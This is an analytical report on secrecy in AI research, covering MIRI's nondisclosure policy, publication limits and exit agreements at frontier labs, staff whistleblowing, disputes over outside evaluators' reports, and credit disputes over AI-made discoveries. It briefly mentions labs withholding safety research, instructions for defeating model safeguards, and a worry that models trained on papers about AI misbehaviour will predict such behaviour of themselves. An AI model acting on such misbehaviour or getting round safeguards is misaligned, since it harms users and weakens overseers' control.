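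Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why publishing might be dangerous. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for an answer instead of one approximate number. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery about AI safety would be harmless to share. Probability theory helped researchers develop programs that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it cannot do this by itself. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might turn out to be more like probability theory, and that nobody could tell in advance.

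Another reason for the policy was to give researchers more freedom to think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose dangers they had not yet worked out. At "closed" retreats, where everyone knew that discussions would stay private, they reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely. Under the policy, researchers could share an idea with colleagues and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to publish it. They also no longer had to spend time defending half-formed intuitions to outsiders.

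The evidence from the retreats is weak because it consists of the participants' own impressions. A few days away from normal work might improve people's thinking even if they published everything afterwards. A better test would compare retreats that differed only in whether the participants expected to publish.

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get feedback, raise money and help others working on the same problems. He called these drawbacks "substantial" but expected research to go faster overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quoted Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, who thought MIRI's decision was useful, if only because others would be able to see its consequences.

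### What became of the private research

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, no longer had enough hope for it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

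Soares did not blame secrecy, and the failure alone is almost no evidence that secrecy did harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that projects this ambitious succeed 10% of the time if researchers publish and 5% if they don't. Secrecy would then halve the chance of success, but 90% of the open projects would fail too. Someone who began with even odds on whether secrecy had this effect or none would, after seeing one secret project fail, raise the probability of harm only slightly:

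0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside. MIRI reported that living and working together had sped up feedback and led to more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from this research. Close contact between colleagues therefore seems to have exposed the project's problems without any publication. Outside readers might have spotted them sooner if MIRI had published the work.

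Specialists who could read the work might also have helped Soares work out whether the theory was bad or MIRI had handled a good one poorly. Without the details, other researchers learned only that MIRI had tried to replace gradient descent and lost hope. They could not tell which ideas it had tested, so could not avoid repeating them. DeepSeek, by comparison, named two methods that had failed for R1 and explained the difficulties with each.

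### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described an earlier stage of its secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would introduce people with similar projects.

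This arrangement depends heavily on one executive noticing every useful connection between projects. A group of ten researchers has 45 possible pairs, and the executive may know too little about each project to see what two of them have in common. Similar rules are normal in classified government work, so MIRI's were not unusual for an organisation that believed its secrets were dangerous. But they hindered a small research group whose members needed one another's ideas.

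*Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021) argued that the secrecy also protected the nondisclosure policy from criticism. Staff and donors could not judge whether MIRI's work was as important as it claimed, or whether the secrecy was necessary, because the relevant information was secret.

Taylor also wrote that being unable to talk about frightening ideas contributed to a severe mental health crisis in 2017. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attributed the crisis mainly to the influence of a social circle outside MIRI. Taylor disputed this explanation. Soares believed Taylor was honestly reporting her memories but had misunderstood some of their conversations. In a later comment on the forum page *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, he called many of her claims "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". The exchange cannot establish how much secrecy contributed to Taylor's illness.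 Taylor left before MIRI announced the 2018 policy, so her account is not direct evidence of how that policy worked.

Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later MIRI team, gave a more specific account of how fear of leaks limited discussion. In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa explained that the team worried about talking even to other safety researchers. It feared that its way of thinking would spread from them to OpenAI and speed up the development of more capable AI. Kwa estimated this risk by multiplying two probabilities, that the way of thinking would be useful to such a company and that it would spread there:

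| Chance that the ideas are useful | Risk if the team is careful (15% chance of spreading) | Risk if it talks widely but doesn't publish (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (Kwa's earlier view) | 7% | 23% |
| 15% (Kwa's later view) | 2% | 8% |

Kwa called every number very rough. On these figures, talking widely added about 16 percentage points of risk under the earlier view but only about 5 under the later one. Kwa concluded that the team had too little evidence for its fears and "should have shared more". Such evidence is hard to get in secret, because a team that doesn't share its ideas with outsiders has little way of learning whether they would find them useful.

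Soares replied that the team had misunderstood its obligations. He said its members owed confidentiality to their team leader, not to Soares himself, and that the leader could use his own judgement about what to share. He accepted that this explanation might not have reached everyone. If so, uncertainty about the rules may have made people more secretive than the rules required.

### Recruitment under secrecy

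Both organisations kept hiring. Apple took on dozens of people for AI work in 2015, according to AppleInsider, and bought the AI startups Perceptio and VocalIQ. Buying companies let Apple acquire skilled staff and finished technology without recruiting each researcher separately, but few organisations could afford to do this.

MIRI's recruitment held up better than Soares had feared. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) forecast six to eight new research staff over the two years to the end of 2019, and MIRI hired eight. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Buck Shlegeris described dividing his time between secret research and recruitment. He taught at workshops on AI risk and interviewed engineers, which let MIRI and its candidates assess each other without published papers. Donors also kept supporting MIRI, and by December 2020 they had given about $6.4 million that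 year, most of it from one foundation, Open Philanthropy.

Hiring numbers leave out people who chose not to apply. Secrecy probably put off fewer of MIRI's candidates than Apple's, because people who shared MIRI's fears could see secrecy as a sign that the organisation took the danger seriously. Apple's candidates could instead join Google or Facebook, which paid well and let them publish. Today's frontier labs compete mainly with other labs that restrict publication, so they may avoid much of the trouble Apple had recruiting in 2015.

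The people who described these problems may not be typical either. Researchers who were unhappy with secrecy had more reason to speak to a reporter or write a long post than those who barely noticed it, but some of the unhappiest may have signed agreements that keep them quiet. Neither case can show how large the effect of secrecy was, because there is no similar organization that published freely to compare with Apple or MIRI.

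### Outside correction and credit

Apple lost less outside correction through secrecy than MIRI did, because it sold products. Anyone could ask Siri and a rival assistant the same question and compare the answers, although this would not reveal why one was worse. MIRI's private research had no users and no benchmark, so once it stopped publishing, outsiders had almost no way to find its mistakes. People can compare a frontier lab's models as they could compare Siri with its rivals, but the lab's unpublished safety research is closer to MIRI's work. Customers can tell when a model writes bad code, but they cannot tell when a lab's private argument that the model is safe contains an error.

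An engineer who left Apple could point to a feature in a product that millions of people used, even if they couldn't prove which part they had built. Someone who had worked only on MIRI's private research had neither a product nor a paper to show. Several MIRI researchers avoided this problem because they also did public work. Scott Garrabrant, for example, developed a mathematical framework for describing agents, which MIRI counted among its most interesting public results of 2020. Taylor also had public work, and when Soares replied to her criticisms, he praised two of her ideas by name, both of which MIRI had let her publish.

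## Staff accounts from frontier labs since 2023

People inside frontier labs can report things that counts of published papers miss, such as which drafts internal reviewers stopped and which colleagues could not discuss their work. But their accounts are hard to check. Many of the critics are anonymous, have left or now work for a competitor, and the executives who answer them are defending their own policies.

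### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, in 2023. The fullest account of how publishing changed afterwards is an April 2025 Financial Times report, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The Financial Times revealed that DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on strategic papers about generative AI and required several approvals before authors could publish.

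According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind's reviewers blocked papers that contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or compared them unfavourably with competitors. They also blocked research on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems because publishing it might have seemed hostile. This included research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. According to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the report, DeepMind responded that it publishes such findings under a policy of "responsible disclosure", which gives the affected company time to fix a flaw first. Both accounts could be true if DeepMind usually published such research but made exceptions.

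One anonymous scientist said that being unable to publish ends a researcher's career, and some gave the publication rules as their direct reason for leaving. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed. According to Nolan, it said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its rules so that its teams could keep contributing to research outside the company. In a January 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and then chief executive, said commercial pressure meant that labs could not share some work as openly as before, which was "a shame" but "understandable" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He counted the retreat from open research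 among the things slowing AI down. His admission is somewhat credible because an executive has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of his own policy, although he also thought that slower progress might be a good thing.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, gave a signed account a month before the Financial Times report. *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) explained why he was leaving Google after seven years. He wrote that getting approval for papers had become considerably harder, and that he had published only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He wanted papers free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He blamed DeepMind's leaders, praised the managers he dealt with every day, and kept the details of his complaints private.

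Carlini pointed out that his steady output made it look from outside as if nothing was wrong. The falling paper counts could therefore understate the problem, because they don't show how long authors had to fight for approval.

He was about to join Anthropic, so he had a reason to think well of it, but he had written most of the explanation for his Google colleagues. Funders were interested in backing a security non-profit he had considered founding, and he also thought briefly about a university post. Although he had resigned over publication rules, he chose another frontier lab rather than the employer with the fewest restrictions, mainly because he could influence the design of large models there before their release.

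### Secrecy between colleagues at OpenAI

The best-known insider account of OpenAI is a July 2025 blog post by Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 to June 2025 and helped build the coding agent Codex. Staff did almost everything on the chat service Slack, and he received about ten emails while he was there, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. OpenAI divided Slack into workspaces with different permissions. It guarded its revenue and spending figures especially closely, according to Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution*.

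Entrepreneur's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* quotes French-Owen calling OpenAI "a very secretive place", where he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. He also regularly read company news in the press before OpenAI had announced it to staff, so the restrictions evidently kept some information from employees but not from journalists. Leaks may also have been one reason for the restrictions, since a company that expects reporters to learn what it tells staff has an incentive to tell fewer people.

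French-Owen had founded a company before he joined OpenAI, and he left on good terms. Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession* reports that he called the job one of the best moves he had ever made. He therefore had little reason to make OpenAI look bad. But he spent about a year there, working on a product, and probably saw less of the research on training new models, which OpenAI has most reason to protect.

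### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed broke it, according to extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The exit terms also put at risk former employees' vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars.

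Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, Altman and other senior executives had signed documents, later leaked, that threatened former employees' equity. They may not have noticed the particular clause, but signing the documents made them responsible for it.

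On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI also removed the ban on criticising the company from its standard exit papers, and released former employees from it unless the company had also promised not to criticise them.

This left confidentiality agreements in place. A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism based entirely on public information. A former employee who is free of that clause can call a lab careless, but a confidentiality agreement may still prevent them from describing what happened there.

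Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs objected to these agreements in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name.

The letter argued that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, because governments and the public lacked the necessary information. Ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them well, since those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the feared risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to:

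- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not retaliate against critics by withholding money they had earned
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not punish people who revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed

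The signatories didn't ask for freedom to publish training methods. A company could accept all four requests and still keep its research secret, although staff might sometimes need to mention a method to explain why it was dangerous.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the accompanying newspaper interviews contained few concrete allegations. The signatories' agreements may have prevented them from giving details, or they may have had few details to give. Outsiders cannot tell which, and this weakens both the critics' case and the company's defence.

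### Meta and Anthropic

Meta's research group FAIR was for years among the most committed corporate defenders of open publication. Yann LeCun, who founded it in 2013, had long argued that good researchers want to publish and that outside scrutiny improves their work. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added another review stage before FAIR could release papers, and that this had annoyed some staff. The following month LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company.

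LeCun left around the time Meta tightened its publication review, but he had other reasons to go. Meta had shifted its attention to a new group that built large language models, which he regarded as a dead end on the way to human-level AI, and it had cut jobs in its research teams. Meta still attracted researchers after tightening review. According to Nolan, it hired 21% of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, more than OpenAI did.

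Anthropic treats methods for building more capable models differently from research on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that the company limited knowledge of its most valuable training improvements to the staff who needed it. Carlini spoke for more than 20 hours with people ranging from co-founders to junior researchers. As he understood it, Anthropic doesn't publish its work on training better models and designing products because it doesn't count that work as research, but it publishes safety work because it believes safety should not be a competitive advantage. Carlini said he had received special treatment and did not know whether other recruits would get the same assurances.

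These speakers differ in how much they risked and what they stood to gain:

| Who is speaking | Named? | Position at the time | Interest that might colour the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind scientists in the Financial Times | No | Current and former staff | Some had left over the rules |
| Carlini | Yes | Moving from DeepMind to Anthropic | Explaining the choice of a new employer |
| Hassabis | Yes | Chief executive of DeepMind | Defending the company's rules |
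| French-Owen | Yes | Former OpenAI engineer | Goodwill towards former colleagues |
| Signatories of the 2024 letter | Seven of 13 | Mostly former OpenAI staff | Seeking protection for people in their own position |
| LeCun | Yes | Leaving Meta | Recruiting researchers to a new company |

### Duplicated work and missed conversations

French-Owen saw three or four prototypes of Codex before OpenAI decided to launch one. He also found about half a dozen software libraries that did the same basic jobs, such as managing queues of tasks, according to Futurism's *Moved Fast and Broke Things*. He attributed the duplication to OpenAI encouraging people to start building without permission and having no central planning committee. One would also expect duplication in a company where teams cannot see one another's work, but a completely open company with OpenAI's habits might duplicate just as much.

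Some duplication is also worth paying for. If each of three independent prototypes has a 40% chance of working well, an invented figure, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

A company may reasonably pay for three attempts to get those odds. The programming contest also supports keeping teams apart, since participants who could read one another's code tried fewer approaches. But someone has to know about all three prototypes to decide whether a fourth is worthwhile, and nobody makes that decision if the teams are hidden from one another and from anyone who could compare them.

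Secrecy more clearly causes duplication between companies, because a lab cannot reuse a rival's unpublished result. Hassabis remembered a time when only a few dozen people worked seriously on AI, and they all knew each other and were mostly good friends. Ideas could pass between them in conversation long before anyone wrote a paper.

Many people at the top labs told Albergotti that ideas still spread well enough, because staff change employers so often that the companies might as well publish. The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a former OpenAI employee similarly said breakthroughs "diffuse around informally".

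Hassabis and these employees may be describing different parts of the field. An engineer who moves between two labs in San Francisco can pass on an idea within weeks, though doing so may breach a confidentiality agreement. A university group that hires nobody from a frontier lab may never hear of the idea. In London, non-compete terms can delay the transfer between labs by months. The idea may also arrive without the experimental results that support it, so the new lab has to take the engineer's word or repeat the experiments.

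### Errors and careers

Reviewers who remove embarrassing results can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Suppose Gemini and a rival model are equally good, and each wins five of ten fair comparisons. If reviewers release all five of Gemini's wins but only one of its losses, readers will see Gemini win five comparisons out of six. The blocking that the DeepMind scientists described would produce this kind of selection. Such selection conceals no method, so a firm's need to protect its technical lead does not justify it.

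Carlini argued that research on security flaws should be open by default because nobody yet understands the field well enough to make it safe alone. Responsible disclosure provides a short delay before publication, which can still help because attackers also read papers. A reviewer who blocks a paper to avoid looking hostile sets no time limit, and the people who use the system may remain unaware of the flaw.

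The accounts contain much less evidence about errors inside companies. Restricted channels could easily prevent someone from noticing a colleague's mistake, but French-Owen did not describe such a case. An employee without access to a project would seldom learn that they could have corrected a mistake in it.

The career complaints are more direct. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and was then asked to build products. Researchers with long publication records could leave, as Carlini did, and he called the ability to dictate his own terms "a huge privilege". Junior colleagues with papers under embargo had less published work to show another employer.

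### What the companies say they gain

Google wanted its researchers to concentrate on Gemini, and teams working on the commercial models got more resources than research teams. Writing a paper and getting it through review takes time that a company could spend on a product. But a closed company can also spend that time on the wrong work. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers blamed that summer's delays to the Gemini 3.5 Pro model on a failure to give coding enough priority. Neither their account nor OpenAI's launch of Codex after seven weeks of work shows how much publication rules affected the outcome.

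The case for protection from theft is stronger, and it comes partly from a critic, William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff and signed the 2024 letter. In September 2024, he told a US Senate subcommittee that, for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He worried that foreign governments would try to steal future systems.

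In the same testimony, Saunders asked for legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear point of contact for them. These requests are compatible with tighter security, because a company can restrict who may copy a model's weights while leaving staff free to discuss whether the model is dangerous. Training methods are harder to protect this way because staff can remember them and take them elsewhere, which gives companies a reason to limit conversation as well as access to files.

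Privacy may also help people argue honestly, since researchers may hold back remarks they expect to appear in the press. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that there was "a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing". Staff gave this some support, telling Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting AI regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. But much of their pressure was public, so it is poor evidence that privacy made the difference. Compartmentalisation also hinders frank debate, because staff can't challenge a project they don't know about.

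### Whether safety findings stay private too

If a lab withholds a method for making models more capable, this mainly hurts its rivals at first, but withholding a way of making models safer may harm everyone who uses other labs' models. *On closed-door AI safety research*, written by a participant in the research training programme MATS, collects statements from current and former staff on whether labs withhold safety research. The author was confident that frontier labs keep some of it internal but much less sure why.

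Staff accounts of OpenAI conflict. Leo Gao, a researcher there, wrote that the company publishes most of its research relevant to extreme risks, but later added that colleagues might not feel as free to ignore objections as he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to such risks. An unnamed former policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. French-Owen wrote that many people at OpenAI worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as abuse and self-harm, and that most of their work went unpublished.

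These accounts may describe different kinds of work. Gao referred to research on extreme risks, while French-Owen included the everyday engineering of filters and other safeguards, which a journal might not accept anyway. Adler's experience is harder to explain this way, because it concerned the same kind of risk that Gao was discussing.

Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it published all its safety research. A few months earlier, a prominent Anthropic researcher had told the post's author that the company's policy was to publish safety work even at a commercial cost, but that some of it went unpublished. Another later said that researchers were "generally very free to publish" but weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it. By "all", the company may have meant all finished work that it considered important, which would be consistent with both researchers' accounts.

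Lack of time probably explains much of the unpublished work. The post also suggests several commercial motives for what its author calls "safety hoarding". A lab might want customers to think that it alone is safe, or hope to comply with future laws before its rivals can. It might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the lab's own models lack it. The author offered these as possible incentives and had no document or witness showing that a lab had acted on them.

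Self-driving car companies provide some evidence that firms think this way. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues that the post cites, people in the industry described safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage, which made companies reluctant to share crash data. The incentive to keep such knowledge private may be stronger there than in AI, because customers and regulators already judge self-driving cars largely by their safety. It would grow in AI if customers or laws demanded more safety.

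Labs also have good reasons to withhold some findings. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards help attackers as long as the model remains in use. Research into how a model works internally may show how to make it more efficient. Early results can cause false alarms. Some researchers worry that a model trained on papers about AI misbehaviour will learn to predict such behaviour from itself.

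Even in hindsight, people disagree about which findings were safe to share. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human intentions. The technique, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, also made chatbots far more useful, which brought the labs revenue and encouraged more work on capabilities. A strict rule against publishing anything that might speed up AI could have kept the technique private, and other companies' models would then have lacked whatever safety it has added to them.

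When a lab keeps a safety technique private, its competitors release models that the technique could have improved. Each company has to pay for its own version of the same research, and outside researchers have to guess which problems the labs are already working on. They may repeat private work, or neglect an obvious problem because they assume someone is already working on it. According to the post, one possible benefit is that every lab then needs its own safety team, and a team that has developed a technique may apply it better than one that has read about it.

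The disagreement is largely about who should judge whether a finding is too dangerous to share. A lab knows most about its own results, but secrecy on safety grounds often serves its commercial interests too, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason was decisive. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a partial alternative to publication. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement to share information through it about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. The public description of the agreement does not clearly cover methods for dealing with those threats, and a competitor would need such methods to make its own models safer.

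### Staff who spoke out in 2026

By late 2026 some researchers were openly criticising their employers, which Curi attributes to the researchers' scarcity. Companies had offered the most sought-after people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and largely relaxed rules let staff comment about the AI race and rivals on the social network X. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed the concerns.

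DeepMind staff objected publicly to a contract that Google signed with the Pentagon in April. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, called its restrictions on military use "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's safety team, resigned over the deal in June after trying for months to change the company's position from inside. Nolan also reports that a group in London began campaigning for union recognition in May, the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier lab.

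They did this even though DeepMind contracts banned staff from criticising the company, including after they left. In November staff petitioned to have the ban removed, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which relays a Washington Post report. Google said that it did not plan to enforce the ban against former employees and had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. It had begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee thought that an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people". A clause can intimidate people even if nobody is sued, just as the engineers in Marx's study left their field because they feared a lawsuit.

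On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused them of sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had recently posted in public about AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). According to Silicon UK, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and it was also unclear then what they had allegedly revealed.

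Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals protected trade secrets, discouraged legitimate warnings, or both without knowing what the three researchers shared. Colleagues who see someone lose a job after contact with a safety organisation may avoid such contact even when the rules allow it, particularly if they are unsure of the limits. Thomas Kwa's team at MIRI became more secretive than its leader thought necessary for a similar reason.

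Staff at these companies therefore have more freedom to express alarm than to share the evidence for it. In November more than two dozen unnamed sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and that some feared executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold models back "even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent delay in training. The number of sources makes it likely that the debate is real, but their accounts cannot establish that the models are as dangerous as some staff believe, because nobody outside the companies can examine the models.

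One proposal in that debate is for the companies to keep their best models for internal use and sell only narrower products based on them. This might prevent misuse by customers, though an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The proposal would also remove outsiders' main remaining check on a closed lab, which is to use its models and see what they do. The public would then depend even more on what employees were willing and allowed to say.

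## Outside researchers who work with closed labs

Closed labs share some inside information with evaluators, outside organisations that test AI models and assess how companies manage the models' risks. Many academics have looser ties to the labs, such as having friends on the staff or regularly entering unfinished research into a lab's chatbot. Both kinds of relationship led to public disputes in the autumn of 2026. Evaluators and companies argued over who controls a published report, and a mathematician and a biologist each questioned whether a lab had made its discovery independently.

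### Who controls an evaluator's report

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

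The companies worried most about embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab and could take its secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator can remember a lab's training methods just as the lab's own staff can. Evaluators may also be easier to attack than the labs. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the risk of leaks is a much better reason to limit copying files or working for competitors than to control a report's conclusions.

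The harder cases involve facts that matter to both rivals and the public. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information about a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions. One likely example is the amount of computation used to develop a model, which helps evaluators judge whether it may have gained dangerous abilities and competitors estimate how efficient the lab's methods are. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists computation and training details among the things it cannot share publicly.

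Evaluators warned that the companies' demands threatened the independence of their tests, as Antonelli (2026) reports in *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA*. Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards or laws, the companies could dictate how others examine their systems. The proposed precautions also have drawbacks. Staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator confined to one lab cannot easily tell whether that lab's safeguards are unusually weak.

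A firm that depends on a lab's fees would also find it hard to refuse the lab's terms. According to an earlier Next Web report that Stan cites, Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, and has said that evaluation should not work this way.

Anthropic replied that the Reuters account did not apply to all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

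A new firm may well misunderstand something, so Anthropic's reason for wanting to see its draft makes sense. But the company could point out errors and leave the final decision to the evaluator, so the same reason doesn't explain why it needs to approve the report. Under OpenAI's rule, readers at least learn that something is missing, but a small cut can matter more than a large one if it removes the main finding. Stricter control is evidently not essential. Reuters also saw a contract, already in use at some labs, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, according to Stan.

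Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of access can matter. For a 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm several assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so readers had to trust its judgement of them.

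A later review gave readers more information. In May 2026 METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research. It published its original review and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on how the two versions differed. METR also promised to revise its review again if changes in Anthropic's final public report affected its opinion.

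### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prizes is for solving a problem about them. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's September report *Why would you ruin your career?* The agents' computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

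The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had unpublished joint work on the Navier-Stokes problem. Live Science reported Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this work. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that the two had also done some of the work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and said this work might have influenced the AI's output.

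Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that OpenAI denied any ties to other research and denied having seen the pair's work. OpenAI also said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

The point about prompts is plausible, because a company cannot train a model on conversations held after training ends. But it doesn't cover what OpenAI's staff might have heard from other mathematicians. Even a rumour that a method was working could have helped them decide where to direct 10,000 agents.

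Specialists on a famous problem all read the same papers and may try the same approach, so they can also arrive at similar proofs independently. Alpöge's employer competes with OpenAI, so the dispute is partly between two labs that both have commercial reasons to want the credit.

### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*). About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to 20 systems, which they wrote up for human readers.

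One of the 20 combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing, but nobody knows what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told The New York Times that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used the information to train later models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which summarises the newspaper's report of 27 September.

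Mestre gave CNN a more cautious account on 8 October. He called Anthropic's discovery "essentially the same finding" as his own, but he did not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and said he could not prove that Anthropic had used it. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and earlier science than Anthropic's description suggested (Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026)).

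Anthropic told The New York Times that it knew of no published work describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team could not read them. Mestre's team had not published, so the statement about published work is compatible with his account. Only the statements about transcripts are relevant to whether his work reached Anthropic's search.

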